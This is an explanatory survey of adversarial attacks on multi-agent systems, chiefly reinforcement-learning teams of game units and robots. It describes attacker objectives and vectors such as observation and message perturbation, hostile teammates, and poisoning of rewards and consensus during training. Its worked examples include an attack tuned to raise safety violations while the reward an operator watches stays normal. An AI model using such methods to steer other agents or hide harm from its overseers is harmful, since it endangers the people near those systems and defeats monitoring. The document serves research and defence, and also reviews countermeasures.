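# What attackers want from multi-agent systems, and how the application sets the harm

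## What attackers of multi-agent systems want, and how researchers describe it

A multi-agent system consists of two or more agents that make their own decisions and affect one another. An agent is any program, robot or controller that observes something and chooses actions, such as a traffic signal that counts waiting cars and sets its own lights, a drone that keeps its place in a swarm, or a language model that answers messages from another model. An attacker may want to control one robot, or may only want to stop the whole service. Researchers describe such attacks by what the attacker wants, what the attacker can access and how much the attacker knows, using terms from both machine learning and computer security.

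### Agents, policies and rewards

*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (Schroeder de Witt, Krawiecka and colleagues, 2025) defines a multi-agent system as a network of two or more autonomous AI agents that make decisions independently, may hold private information, and interact by communicating directly or by changing a shared environment. The agents typically pursue their own goals or goals delegated to them, and they can adapt to what the others do. The definition covers cooperative teams as well as looser systems whose members have competing aims. The paper focuses mostly on agents that run on large language models and communicate in free-form text, but its definition also fits trained controllers and robot teams, and research on attacks uses the term for all of these.

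They also argue that security in these systems is "non-compositional", meaning that agents that are safe individually can form an unsafe system. In a hypothetical warehouse, two robots carry crates through an aisle wide enough for only one of them, with a bay halfway along where one can wait while the other passes. Each robot stops when something blocks its way, which is sensible for a robot working alone. But if the two enter from opposite ends, they both stop when they meet and stay there until someone intervenes.

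A robot's policy is the rule that turns what it observes into an action. A programmer can write the policy by hand, or the robot can learn it by trial and error, which is called reinforcement learning. The robot acts, receives a number called the reward, and adjusts its policy to maximize its total reward over time. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (Schott, Delas and colleagues, 2024) gives this total as r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ and so on, where r₀ is the reward at the present step, r₁ is the reward at the next, and γ (the discount factor) is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With γ at 0.9, a crate worth 10 points that reaches the loading dock two steps from now counts for 8.1 points now. Robot A can therefore learn to wait in the bay, which brings no immediate reward, because waiting lets crates through later.

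Multi-agent reinforcement learning trains several agents in this way while the others also act. This is harder than training one agent, because each agent's surroundings now include others whose behaviour keeps changing. The agents may share one reward as a cooperative team, compete for it, or do some of both. Designers often train the whole team together on one computer, then let each agent run separately on its own partial view. Liu, McCalmon and colleagues, in *Weaponizing Actions in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, add that operators of safety-critical systems normally validate a trained policy and then freeze it. An attacker who gets in during training can change what the agents learn, but once the policy is frozen, an attacker can only exploit the weaknesses it already has.

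### Four kinds of objective

The standard classification of attacks on multi-agent systems comes from *SoK* ("systematisation of knowledge"), a survey by Standen, Kim and Szabo (2023) that appeared in *ACM Computing Surveys* in 2025. They narrowed 350 papers to 57 and considered only attacks on agents already at work, excluding attacks on training. For each attack, they recorded the objective, the information the attacker needs and the attack vector, which is the point at which the attacker interferes.

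They found four kinds of objective. The loosest is the untargeted attack, in which the attacker wants the agent to behave differently but does not care how. If Robot A was about to enter the aisle, the attack succeeds if the robot instead waits, reverses, or turns into the wrong row.

A more demanding attacker wants to force a chosen action, such as robot A braking at a moment the attacker picks. The idea comes from attacks on image classifiers, where the attacker tries to make the classifier give one particular wrong label rather than any wrong label.

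Other attackers want the system to end up in a chosen state, such as robots A and B standing nose to nose in the middle of the aisle. No single action produces that state, so the attacker needs a series of decisions from both robots, but may not care which decisions lead there.

Finally, an attack can target the reward. The attacker may want the team to deliver as few crates per hour as possible. This class also includes attackers who maximise their own reward, for instance by getting their parcels to the dock ahead of everyone else's. Teams of language models usually work from written instructions rather than a running score, so lowering their reward has to mean something like making the task fail.

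Early research studied attacks that lower scores much more than attacks that steer agents toward a chosen state or action. Standen and colleagues cite 27 papers under reward and 15 under untargeted attacks, but only four under chosen states and three under chosen actions, with a few papers in more than one class. They found no attack that perturbed messages between agents to bring about a chosen state or action.

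Schott and colleagues derive almost the same four classes differently, by asking whether the attacker aims to affect only the agent's next decision or the whole run, and whether the attacker wants a particular outcome. Changing the next decision to any other is what the earlier survey calls an untargeted attack, and changing it to a chosen one is the forced action. Over a whole run, the attacker either lowers the reward or maximises a purpose-built score, such as one that rises when a vehicle crashes. Unlike the earlier survey, Schott and colleagues also apply "untargeted" to attacks that lower the reward.

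### The attacker's problem

All of these objectives fit one general form. The attacker looks for the interference δ that solves

maximise J(π, δ), subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

where π stands for the agents' policies, J for the attacker's own score of what happens, and ‖δ‖ for the size of the interference. The limit ε is the attack budget. If the attacker wants fewer crates, J is the team's reward with a minus sign in front. If the attacker wants the robots nose to nose, J could count the minutes they spend that way.

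The problem is only interesting if the attacker has a budget, because an attacker who can rewrite everything the robots see will nearly always win. A budget can limit how strongly the attacker interferes, how often, and with which parts of the system. *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Jiang and Kong, 2026) sets two such limits. The attacker may disturb the observations of at most m agents, and each disturbance must stay within ε, roughly the scale of a sensor error. To keep the attack stealthy, the paper also requires that the team's reward not drop by more than a set amount, since an operator watching the reward would notice a larger drop.

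The form also shows how an attacker can find a good attack without special insight. Once the robots' policies are frozen, the robots are part of the attacker's environment, as predictable or as random as the conveyor belts. The attacker has its own actions and reward, so it can train by ordinary reinforcement learning. According to *Optimal Attack and Defense for Reinforcement Learning* (2023), an attacker can efficiently compute the best attack on a fixed policy, but finding the best policy against attacks on observations is NP-hard in general, even to approximate. No known method solves every case of such a problem in a reasonable time as the problem grows. This is a worst-case result, so a particular warehouse may be quite easy to defend.

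As for where the interference enters, Standen and colleagues name five attack vectors:

- In action perturbation, the attacker alters the action after the agent has chosen it, so that robot A decides to stop and rolls on.
- In observation perturbation, the attacker alters what the agent senses, and robot A sees an empty aisle that is not empty.
- In communication perturbation, the attacker intercepts and changes a genuine message on its way from one agent to another.
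- In malicious communications, the attacker sends the agents new messages of its own.
- In natural adversarial examples, the attacker only takes actions that the environment allows anyone to take, and uses them to put the agents into situations they handle badly.

The last of these requires the least from an attacker. Liu and colleagues give the example of a pedestrian, who cannot add noise to chosen pixels in a self-driving car's camera or make a building vanish, but can step into the road. Standen and colleagues call this vector the most feasible, but also the hardest to use well and the least effective.

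Among other things, the list leaves out the reward signal, which an attacker can corrupt only while agents are learning. *Camouflage Adversarial Attacks on Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) proposes changing how objects look to the agents and presents this as a new form of attack, though it is similar to observation perturbation. *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey of attacks on learning agents in general, found that most attacks target the agent's observations and surroundings, and relatively few target its rewards or actions.

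Attackers also differ in what they know. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the agent's internal workings, including the exact policy and its parameters. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only observe the agent's behaviour. They may train an imitation of the agent and attack that, hoping the attack also works on the original. A few attacks use no information about the agent, such as rotating its camera image or adding random noise.

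Few real attackers would have white-box knowledge, as researchers who assume it generally admit. They defend the assumption with the argument Nodari (2023) makes in the master's thesis *Adversarial Attacks to Reward Machine-based Reinforcement Learning*, that an attacker with unlimited knowledge shows the most damage any realistic attacker could do. This holds only if the researcher has found the best attack, which is seldom certain. *Adversarial Attack on Black-Box Multi-Agent by Adaptive Perturbation* (2025) objects that research on multi-agent systems usually rests on unrealistic assumptions, and proposes a black-box method that picks the most important agent and disturbs what that agent observes.

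An attacker's lack of knowledge may protect a system less than hoped. In *Constrained Black-Box Attacks Against Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a simple attack needed less information than attacks that first train an imitation of the agents, yet in several tasks it matched or beat them. Those other attacks also lacked inside access, so the result does not show that inside access is useless to an attacker.

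### Control, disruption and gain

The four classes are defined by the quantity the attacker optimises. They do not distinguish attacks by who benefits, or by whether the attacker needs the system to keep working.

Nodari illustrates the difference between disruption and control with an agent that manages an investment portfolio. An attacker who wants disruption makes the agent choose bad investments so that its owner loses money, while one who wants control steers it towards investments that profit the attacker. Control usually requires more knowledge of the agent, and it is harder to detect because the agent still seems to be doing its job. Nodari chose to study disruption, arguing that it applies more widely. Only some tasks give an outsider a reason to want specific behaviour, but almost anyone who deploys an agent could have a rival who wants it to fail.

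An attacker can also control one agent in order to disrupt others. The attacker Liu and colleagues describe takes over one member of a cooperating team and uses its actions against the rest, either to lower the team's reward or to lure teammates into a dangerous state. In the warehouse, that would mean controlling robot A completely in order to disrupt robot B. Calling this "an attack that achieves control" would be misleading, because it describes what happens to robot A but leaves out the disruption to robot B.

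An attacker's private gain is separate from the damage done to others. Standen and colleagues describe an experiment in which Blumenkamp and colleagues trained a self-interested agent to send messages to a cooperative team. The agent sought to maximise its own reward, and the team's losses were a side effect. Similarly, a thief who reroutes one in a thousand of a warehouse's crates wants the other 999 to arrive on time. A competitor who wants the warehouse shut during the December rush also gains, but only through the damage. A saboteur may gain nothing. The same mathematical objective, fewer crates per hour, describes what both the competitor and the saboteur want, but captures almost nothing of what the thief wants.

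Defenders rarely know which attacker they face. In *Bayesian Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Against Unknown Adversaries*, Kazari and Dán (2026) point out that most work on robust agents assumes an attacker who minimises the team's reward, and trains the team to do as well as possible against that worst case. They argue that such a team can do badly against an attacker with another aim, or against a teammate that is merely broken. For example, a robot B that expects sabotage might refuse to enter the aisle whenever robot A behaves oddly, which is wasteful when A isn't hostile and just has a flat battery. Kazari and Dán propose grouping attacks by how much each one reduces the team's reward, training against the worst attack in each group, and letting the agents revise their beliefs about what they are facing as they go.

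### Success and severity

An attack's success rate is the share of attempts in which the attacker achieves their objective. Its severity is how much harm a successful attack causes. Both depend on the attacker, the agents and the budget, but severity also depends on what the agents are connected to, so attacks that achieve the same objective can cause very different amounts of harm.

| Objective | The attack succeeds when | Mild result | Grave result |
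|---|---|---|---|
| Any change of behaviour | Robot A does something it would not have done | It waits two seconds longer | It swerves into a worker |
| A chosen action | Robot A brakes at the chosen moment | One crate arrives late | A forklift runs into it from behind |
| A chosen state | Both robots stand nose to nose | Staff separate them within a minute | They block the way out during a fire |
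| Lower reward | Fewer crates reach the dock | A slow night shift | A hospital's medicines miss the lorry |

Standen, Kim and Szabo (2026), in *Finding the Weakest Link*, point out that an attack can succeed in changing an agent's action without hurting the team, because a task often has several good solutions. If an attack makes robot A take the next aisle and that aisle is free, the crate still arrives. They therefore tried attacks that push the agent towards the action it rates worst. These do more damage when they work, but they expect them to work less often, since a well-trained agent is harder to move that far. Some of the teams they attacked scored better than teams left alone, which they take as a sign that the original training was imperfect.

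So researchers often report lost reward instead, which at least measures what the team achieved. But the percentage lost depends on where the designers set the zero on the reward scale. Suppose the robots earn a point per crate and an attack cuts their hourly total from 100 to 60, a fall of 40 per cent. If the team also received a flat bonus of 100 points every hour, the same attack would cut the total from 200 to 160, a fall of 20 per cent, although the robots would deliver the same number of crates in both cases.

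Kazari and Dán use a measure that avoids this, which they call "severity". They divide the reward lost by the most that any attack through the same agent could have taken away while the rest of the team followed its normal policy. If the worst possible attack leaves 20 crates an hour, then an attack that leaves 60 scores (100 − 60) / (100 − 20), or 0.5, and the flat bonus cancels out. Severity is useful, but it measures the share of possible reward that the team loses, so it would be 0.5 whether the crates held balloons or blood for transfusion.

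Harm can also grow without lowering the reward. A reward that counts crates does not reflect a near miss with a worker, or a collision, unless the designer includes it. Zhu and colleagues studied agents that receive a separate safety cost for crossing set limits, and designed an attack that tries to raise this cost without changing the reward. In one test on simulated robot hands, the attack raised the safety cost from zero to 21.4 while the reward rose slightly, from 618.7 to 626.6, so an operator watching only the reward would have seen no sign of a problem.

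Standen and colleagues had already warned that reward and win rate do not easily reveal the weakness that an attack on actions exploits. They suggested measuring regret, the gap between the action the agent took and the best one in hindsight. Regret would locate the weak decision more precisely, but like the safety cost, it only measures what happens inside the simulation. To estimate harm from any of these measures, a researcher has to add facts about the application: how fast the robots move and how much they weigh, whether people share the aisle, what is in the crates, and how soon somebody can take over the warehouse by hand. A paper that reports only lost reward leaves these facts out, so its result could mean a great deal of harm or none.

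## Making a cooperating team fail: games and simulated robots

Computer games make it easy to test attacks on learned teams, because a game can run thousands of times and has a score. Lin, Dzeparoska and colleagues (2020) used the strategy game StarCraft II in *On the Robustness of Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, which they believed was the first study of attacks on cooperative teams. Five units, each with its own learned policy, fought five enemy units of the same types. The attacker altered what one unit on the learned team observed. The team's average reward fell from 20 to 9.4, and its win rate from 98.9% to 0%.

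### One bad member in a team of five

The attacker has to work out which wrong action would hurt the team most and then make the unit take it. Lin and colleagues handled these as separate steps.

In the first step, they froze the policies of the other four units and trained a new policy for the victim, a unit called a Stalker, to minimize the team's reward. With the teammates fixed, ordinary reinforcement learning was enough. The resulting policy gives the action the attacker would like the Stalker to take at each moment. This step requires only running the game with the agents in it.

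In the second step, the attacker, who can't give the Stalker orders, induces that action by changing the 96 numbers that describe what the Stalker observes, such as its own health. The attack uses the Stalker's network to find changes that make the wanted action score highest, so it requires white-box knowledge. The changes added up to 8.3 on average across all 96 numbers, each of which ranges from −1 to 1.

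The most harmful action may be one that the Stalker rates so poorly that no small change will produce it. Lin and colleagues therefore penalised the first policy for choosing actions rated far below the Stalker's top-rated one. The combined attack cut the reward by 10.62 points, almost as much as controlling the Stalker directly, which cut it by 10.65. An attack that only tried to stop the Stalker from taking its top-rated action was much less effective, and the team still won 28.7% of its games.

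To see how much damage the Stalker could do, they also chose its actions themselves, in 500 games for each method:

| How the Stalker's actions were chosen | Average reward | Games won |
|---|---|---|
| Its normal policy | 20.00 | 99.8% |
| At random | 11.10 | 3.4% |
| The action it rated worst | 10.52 | 1.0% |
| The policy trained to hurt the team | 9.39 | 0% |

When one member merely acts at random, the team almost always loses, which largely explains why an attack on one member can defeat the whole team. The two sides are evenly matched, so a team with a useless Stalker is in effect fighting four against five, using tactics it learned when all five members were contributing. A team with more members than it needs might be hurt less by losing one. The attack also looks milder when measured by reward than by win rate, since the team kept nearly half its reward while losing every game.

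The trained policy was worse for the team than random behaviour. The Stalker left its team at once and hid until the others were almost beaten. It then approached the enemy, usually backed away once in sight, and died. Sometimes it lured teammates along.

### Choosing where the team ends up

The StarCraft attacker wanted the team to lose, no matter how. *Attacking c-MARL More Effectively* (Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, 2022) has the attacker choose a specific failure state and push the agents towards it. Each team of agents controls a single simulated robot. Two agents control one leg each in the two-legged Walker, and four do so in the four-legged Ant. The target for the Walker was a height of zero, which means it has fallen over, and the target for the other robots was a speed of zero.

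To steer a robot into a state, the attacker has to predict what its movements will lead to. Pham and colleagues first trained a model f that predicts the robot's next state from its present state and the agents' actions. At each step, the attack then looks for the change δ to the victim's observations that solves

minimise d(f(s, π(s + δ)), s_fail), subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

where s is the present state, π(s + δ) the actions that the agents choose after the change, s_fail the failure state, and d the distance between the predicted state and the failure state. The attack only looks one step ahead, but it repeats the calculation at every step.

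The attack worked about as well with a rough model, trained in a single pass through 200,000 recorded movements, as with one trained in a hundred passes through a million. On the Ant, with a small budget, it reduced the reward by 66% more than a version of Lin and colleagues' attack adapted to these robots. In one run the Ant flipped over and the run ended after 440 steps, although the failure state the researchers had set by hand was only a halt.

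An attacker who doesn't know what failure looks like can pick a target state from the recordings. Pham and colleagues used the state that followed the movement with the lowest reward, and on the walking robots this worked at least as well as a state they had chosen themselves. But a state picked this way is only a stand-in for low reward, and the researchers scored the attack by lost reward rather than by how often the robot reached the chosen state. Their results are therefore good evidence that aiming at a bad state lowers the reward efficiently, but weaker evidence that an attacker can put a robot into any state they like.

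In *Hijacking Robot Teams Through Adversarial Communication* (Wu, Ye and colleagues, 2023), the attacker corrupts the messages between robots and leaves their sensors alone. The attacker aims to drive the robots away from their normal behaviour and so lower their reward, not to steer them to a chosen destination as the title might suggest.

The attacker never sees that reward. They record what the robots observe, send and do, and use the recordings to train a model that imitates each robot. They assume that the robots' usual actions are good for the robots, so they train an attack policy to make the robots act unusually, with more reward for less likely actions. All of this happens offline, so the robots' operators would see no failed attempts. Each message has 16 bits, and the policy chooses which ones to flip, with a penalty for each flip.

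Wu and colleagues compared this with flipping the same number of bits at random. In one game, agents with limited sight had to find a moving target together. Random flips had almost no effect because the agents also relied on what they saw themselves, but the learned flips made them ignore the target even when they saw it. In another game, a speaker told a listener which of three coloured goals to go to. The learned attack sent the listener to the wrong colour by flipping about 8% of the bits. The attack also worked on small physical robots. The listener reached its goal in none of the recorded positions under the learned attack and in about a third under random flipping, though these figures average only three runs.

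### A teammate that misleads the others

A hostile member of the team may not need to alter anything. *Attacking Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning by Adversarial Minority Influence* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2023) introduced adversarial minority influence, in which the attacker controls one agent and moves it in ways that the rules allow. The other agents see it move and respond. The attacker does not need to know how their policies work internally, but trains in a simulator that reveals the full state of the game and the attacker's reward. Once deployed, the hostile agent uses only its own observations.

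The name comes from social psychology, where it refers to a few people swaying a majority. To train an agent to do this, Li and colleagues needed a measure of influence. A common one is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one agent's action reveals about another's:

I(A; V) = H(V) − H(V | A)

Here A is the hostile agent's action, V is a teammate's next action, and H is uncertainty. H(V | A) is the uncertainty about V that remains once A is known. All of these quantities are conditional on the state of the game and the other agents' actions.

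But the hostile agent can score well on this measure by conforming. If it goes along with its teammates' plans, its actions predict theirs very well, yet it has changed nothing. Li and colleagues therefore dropped the second term, which rewards conforming, and replaced the remaining aim, making a teammate unpredictable, with a more specific one. A second learner proposes a target action for each teammate, aiming for a combination that harms the team over time. The hostile agent earns a bonus for bringing its teammates' predicted actions closer to those targets. When the researchers used ordinary mutual information instead, the attack was often weaker than with no influence bonus.

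The method beat earlier attacks in ten of twelve simulated tasks. In a StarCraft battle of ten units against eleven, the hostile unit caused its team to split into two groups that reached the enemy at different times. The units also spread their shots over many enemies instead of concentrating on one as they normally would.

Li and colleagues then tested the new attack on ten small wheeled robots that had learned to gather in one place, with ten runs for each method. The attacker's score was the distance between all the robots, including the hostile one, so the hostile robot could raise it just by driving away. With the earlier attacks, it did so while the other nine gathered as usual. With the new attack, one of the nine went to join the hostile robot. This effect is modest, but it shows influence more clearly than the score does, because another robot changed its behaviour.

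### Which wrong action to aim for

Corrupting every message takes a lot of effort and is easy to notice. *Finding the Weakest Link*, by Standen and colleagues, describes an attack that alters only a few of the messages that one agent receives. The attacker is assumed to have white-box knowledge and uses it to estimate how strongly a potential victim would react to a small change in each message. The attacker then uses these estimates to choose which agent to target, which messages to alter and when.

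The attacker still has to decide what reaction to aim for. The three loss functions in the paper, which are formulas for scoring a possible change to a message, amount to three different objectives. Suppose robot A, at the entrance to the narrow warehouse aisle, rates its three possible actions by the reward it expects:

| Action | Robot A's rating | Gap from the best action | Share of the weighted loss |
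|---|---|---|---|
| Enter the aisle | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Wait in the bay | 9 | 1 | 1/7 |
| Reverse | 4 | 6 | 6/7 |

The *untargeted loss*, which earlier attacks used, makes entering less likely. It counts waiting and reversing equally as successes, although waiting does the team almost no harm. The *maximum loss* ignores waiting and makes reversing more likely, because robot A rates reversing worst. The attack therefore forces a specific action, chosen using robot A's own ratings.

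The *weighted loss* is a compromise. It scores a change to a message by

L = Σ w(a) log p(a)

where p(a) is the probability of action a after the change, calculated from the agent's ratings, and w(a) is that action's gap divided by the sum of all the gaps. The attacker tries to make L as large as possible. Reversing gets six times the weight of waiting, but waiting still counts for something if reversing proves too hard to induce. In effect, the attacker accepts a less harmful action in exchange for a better chance of success.

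Standen and colleagues tested the attack in thirty scenarios, drawn from simple navigation, chases and a traffic-junction game. It did the most damage in half of them, where it beat the other attacks by 42% on average. It tended to work best in more complex games, when it was used more often, and when the agents shared everything they observed rather than sending short learned messages. At least one of the two new loss functions, maximum and weighted, beat the untargeted loss in most of the games.

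Both rely on the victim's ratings being right, which would explain why some attacked teams did better than teams left alone. If robot A wrongly rates reversing as its worst action, an attacker who makes it reverse may help the team. A failed attack may therefore mean that the team is robust or that it was badly trained.

### Disagreement without inside knowledge

The attacker in *Constrained Black-Box Attacks Against Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* can read and change what the agents observe, but knows nothing about their ratings, actions or rewards. The attacker uses this access to make the agents disagree about where things are. For example, two agents trying to catch a moving target will struggle if each sees it in a different place.

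The attacker trains a network to predict each agent's observations from those of the others. Agents in the same game see related things, so the prediction error is normally small. The attacker then searches for small changes to the observations that make the error as large as possible, on the theory that agents cannot coordinate when their observations are inconsistent. As few as 1,000 recorded steps were enough to train the network. Across 22 tasks, the attack worked best when the agents could see much of their surroundings, because their observations were then easier to predict from one another.

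By default, the attack changes every agent's observations, which is a lot of access for an attacker with so little knowledge. It stayed strong when it changed the observations of at least half the agents. The paper also tests an attacker who cannot read the observations. This attacker shifts each agent's observations in a direction perpendicular to the shifts for the other agents, so that the errors do not line up. This often did more damage than random noise, but only slightly more in three of the six StarCraft games.

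A team under attack may also finish its task late. In a game where agents collect food from a grid, the first attack made runs up to 285% longer at the largest budget. With small budgets the delay was usually much smaller, and in a few cases the attacked team finished sooner.

### Breaking a limit while the score holds

In all of these studies, the attacker mainly tries to lower the team's score or keep it from reaching its goal. The attack by Zhu and colleagues instead pushes a team's safety cost over its limit, which may not lower the team's score at all.

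Reward and safety cost can rise together because safety limits restrict how the agents can earn reward. A delivery driver who ignores the speed limit, for example, may well arrive earlier. In one version of the attack, the attacker picks actions with a high expected reward, and the safety cost rises as a result. In the other, the attacker picks actions specifically to raise the safety cost.

The attacker alters the observations of a few agents, but must reckon with the others, who may notice a dangerous move and make room for it. Zhu and colleagues call this "cooperative resistance". Their attack plans for it by solving

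max over a, min over v, of Q(s, a, v)

where s is the state of the game, a the actions that the attacker wants from the compromised agents, v the other agents' response, and Q the predicted safety cost, or the predicted reward in the first version. The attacker chooses the actions that do best even after the most helpful response, within a limit on how far the others can adjust. A second step then finds small changes to the observations that produce those actions.

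They also proved an upper limit on the harm that disturbing the observations can do in one step. The limit is proportional to m²ε, where m is the number of compromised agents and ε is the largest disturbance allowed, so doubling the number of compromised agents quadruples it. Real attacks can do far less harm than the limit allows, and in the tests a larger disturbance did not always do more harm.

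The main experiment used four teams, each trained by a different method. The attack raised the safety cost of one team, a simulated robot hand, from zero to 21.4, and that of another from 66.1 to 129.8. Random noise of the same size left the first team's cost at zero, so a tester who tried only noise would have concluded that the team was safe.

Zhu and colleagues argue that safety limits can help an attacker, because agents become more predictable when they trust one another to respect those limits. All four teams had safety training, and it was not enough to keep them safe. But there was no comparable team without the training, so the results cannot show whether it made the teams easier to attack.

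### Training under attack and filtering messages

Adversarial training trains a team while an attacker interferes, so the agents learn policies that still earn reward under attack. Lee, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Breaking Adversarial Learning Framework for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, argue that the attackers in earlier versions mostly pushed agents towards low-value actions. Teams therefore learned to cope with bad moves but had little practice at working when coordination broke down.

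Lee and colleagues' training attack repeatedly divides the team into two groups. It hides the parts of one group's observations that reveal most about the other, and alters actions so that the groups' behaviour becomes less connected. They proved that the team can treat this interference as part of the rules of a new game, so standard training methods still apply. Teams trained this way held up better than teams trained with earlier methods, both against a range of attacks and when some members were missing.

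That last result matters for the StarCraft team that lost its Stalker, since a team that has practised with missing members should depend less on any one of them. Such practice may help less against adversarial minority influence, in which a hostile teammate exploits the influence that agents have on one another. Lee and colleagues' attack weakens that influence instead, and a team may cope with losing a member without learning to ignore one that misleads it. Kazari and Dán object to worst-case training on similar grounds, since a team prepared for one attacker can do badly against another.

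Filtering instead has the receiving agent try to recognise bad messages and ignore or repair them. *Towards High Semantic Fidelity* (2026) describes several versions. One learns what normal messages look like and relies less on unusual ones, another detects malicious messages and then tries to restore the originals, and a third combines decisions based on different subsets of the messages. Such methods typically add stages to the communication, so the team needs more computation to train and run.

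Filtering is easier when most messages are honest. Tu, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Attacks On Multi-Agent Communication*, found that a corrupted message could severely reduce performance even when it looked the same as a normal one, but that it did less harm as the number of honest agents grew. Some defences rely on most messages being honest. Wu and colleagues point out that an earlier defence assumed that no more than half of the messages reaching an agent were malicious, but their own attacker sits between the robots and can alter all of the messages.

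An attacker can also send corrupted values that stay within the range a filter accepts. *Fully Byzantine-Resilient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how these values can still bias the result when agents exchange, during training, what they have learned. Each agent also filters separately, so different agents may keep different information. The paper proposes that agents relay one another's messages so that a receiver can compare copies from different routes. This works only if the attacker controls a limited number of routes.

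To defend against their attack, Wu and colleagues suggest adding a parity bit, which records whether the number of ones in a message is odd or even. That would catch a single flipped bit but miss two, and an attacker who knew about it could flip the parity bit as well. A cryptographic code computed with a secret key would be much harder to get around. It would not stop a hijacked robot that holds the key, though, and no message filter protects a robot whose sensors give false readings.

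Zhu and colleagues suggest defending against attacks on safety limits by comparing the safety cost a team expects with the safety cost it incurs. An operator who watched both might notice a problem while the reward still looked normal.

### From a score to physical harm

A score is useful for comparing attacks on the same team under the same conditions. It shows that flipping chosen bits does more harm than flipping random ones, and that a team of five needs its Stalker. Assessing physical harm requires looking at what the score counts.

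In Wu and colleagues' games, for example, a "collision" means that an agent has reached its target, so fewer collisions mean a more successful attack. Without that definition, a reader could mistake the drop in collisions for a gain in safety. The testbed did not allow the physical robots to touch, and the researchers counted a collision whenever circles drawn around two robots overlapped in the recorded paths.

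The Walker simulation ends when the robot falls, which is about when physical harm would begin. The lower score reflects the reward the robot missed after falling, and would be the same whether a real robot landed on a mat or on a person.

Delay is easier to relate to real-world harm. A robot team that takes twice as long uses more energy and holds up whoever is waiting for it, though the amount of harm still depends on the job. A safety cost can come closer still to measuring physical harm if its limits correspond to real ones, such as the distance between two vehicles. Even then, a total of 21.4 could come from many slight breaches or a few serious ones.

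These experiments also start after the attacker has gained access, so the 0% win rate in StarCraft doesn't show how hard it would be to gain the ability to change what the Stalker sees. The games don't include an operator who might notice the odd behaviour and stop the machines. Zhu and colleagues' attack took about 0.6 seconds to calculate each step, which may be too slow against a real robot hand that adjusts its grip many times a second.

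## Steering what a group of agents learns to do

An attacker who interferes while agents are still learning can choose the policy they end up with. The attacks on StarCraft units and simulated robots targeted agents that had already been trained, so the attacker had to keep interfering. Agents that have learned the attacker's policy follow it without further interference, and their operators may then freeze that policy and deploy it.

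### One member that never gives way

Figura, Kosaraju and Gupta (2021), in *Adversarial attacks in consensus-based multi-agent reinforcement learning*, studied a group whose members learn partly by averaging. Each agent receives a private reward, but the group wants to maximise the average of everyone's rewards. Each agent therefore keeps an estimate of that average, and of how much reward the group can expect from each state. A round of learning has four steps:

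1. Each agent acts, receives its reward and nudges its estimates towards what it has just seen.
2. It adjusts its policy slightly in the direction that its estimates rate as better for the group.
3. It sends its estimates to its neighbours.
4. It replaces its estimates with a weighted average of its own and its neighbours'.

Averaging spreads information about rewards without any agent having to reveal its own rewards. The attacker is a member that skips the fourth step. It learns from its own reward alone, then sends out its estimates as if they described the whole group.

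Suppose five warehouse robots are estimating how many points the team earns by using the north aisle. Four honest robots start with estimates of 2, 3, 4 and 5, while a hostile robot sends 10 every round. If each honest robot replaces its estimate with the average of all five numbers each round, all four move to 4.8, then to 5.84, and the gap to 10 keeps shrinking by a fifth per round. After twenty rounds, their estimates are about 9.93.

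The honest robots' own rewards pull their estimates back, but this pull fades because the algorithm gradually shrinks the nudges in the first step so that the estimates can settle, while the averaging stays at full strength. Figura, Kosaraju and Gupta proved that the attacker's estimates converge to those of an agent learning alone, and that disagreement within the group shrinks to zero. Everyone's estimates therefore converge to the attacker's. The policies change more slowly than the estimates, so they end up improving the attacker's objective. The attacker can also make up its own rewards, which lets it pursue almost any objective.

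In a simulation, five agents moved around a 6×6 grid, and each lost reward for being far from its own target cell and for collisions. After 200 rounds of training without an attacker, all five reached their cells, but when one member was hostile, only that member reached its cell. This shows that the others fail at their own tasks, but it is weaker evidence on whether they serve the attacker, since all they could do for it in this game was keep out of its way. The proof is better evidence on that point, though it assumes simpler estimates than the neural networks in the simulation.

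### Making every other choice look worse

*Efficient Adversarial Attacks on Online Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Liu and Lai, 2023) describes an outside attacker positioned between the agents and their environment. The attacker can replace an agent's action before it takes effect, or a reward before the agent receives it. The agents do not know that anyone is interfering.

The attacker has a target policy for each agent and tries to keep two totals low over T steps of learning. The loss counts how often agents depart from the target. The cost adds the number of actions the attacker replaces to the sizes of its changes to rewards. An attack is "efficient and successful" if both totals grow more slowly than T, so that the average interference per step falls towards zero. The cost measures only the attacker's effort, so an attack that takes little effort may still do a lot of harm.

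If the attack works, the agents follow the target policy nearly all the time. If the attacker changed their rewards or actions even slightly each time they did so, the total manipulation would grow in proportion to T. The attacker therefore has to leave the target behaviour alone and make the alternatives look worse.

For example, suppose two agents each earn 10 if both choose A, 4 if both choose B, and 0 if they choose differently. The attacker wants both to choose B, and wants B to look better by at least 1 whatever the other agent does. If the other agent plays B, then B is already better by 4. If the other plays A, then A is better by 10, so the attacker must shift the comparison by 11. One way to do this without showing any reward outside the normal range of 0 to 10 is:

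| Choices of agents 1 and 2 | True rewards | Rewards the agents see |
|---|---|---|
| A and A | 10 and 10 | 0 and 0 |
| A and B | 0 and 0 | 0 and 1 |
| B and A | 0 and 0 | 1 and 0 |
| B and B | 4 and 4 | 4 and 4 |

The attacker alters rewards only while the agents are still trying A. Once both play B, they see true rewards, and the pair earns 8 per round instead of 20.

The agents may also keep playing B after the attacker has gone, because an agent's reward drops from 4 to 0 if it alone switches to A. Both playing B was already a Nash equilibrium of the true game, meaning that no agent gains by changing its choice alone. If a target policy isn't an equilibrium, the agents might abandon it if they went on learning from true rewards.

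### Altering rewards, actions or both

Liu and Lai proved that an attacker who can alter only actions, or only rewards, will fail in some games, even with full knowledge of the environment.

The counterexample for actions is a game in which two agents earn 1 each if both cooperate, 0.5 each if only one does, and 0.1 each if both defect. The attacker wants both to defect. By replacing actions, the attacker can only give the agents a mixture of the game's true rewards, none of which is below 0.1. To make defecting look better than the alternatives, the attacker has to replace the agents' actions some of the time even when both defect. The attacker can never stop doing this, so the number of replaced actions grows in proportion to T.

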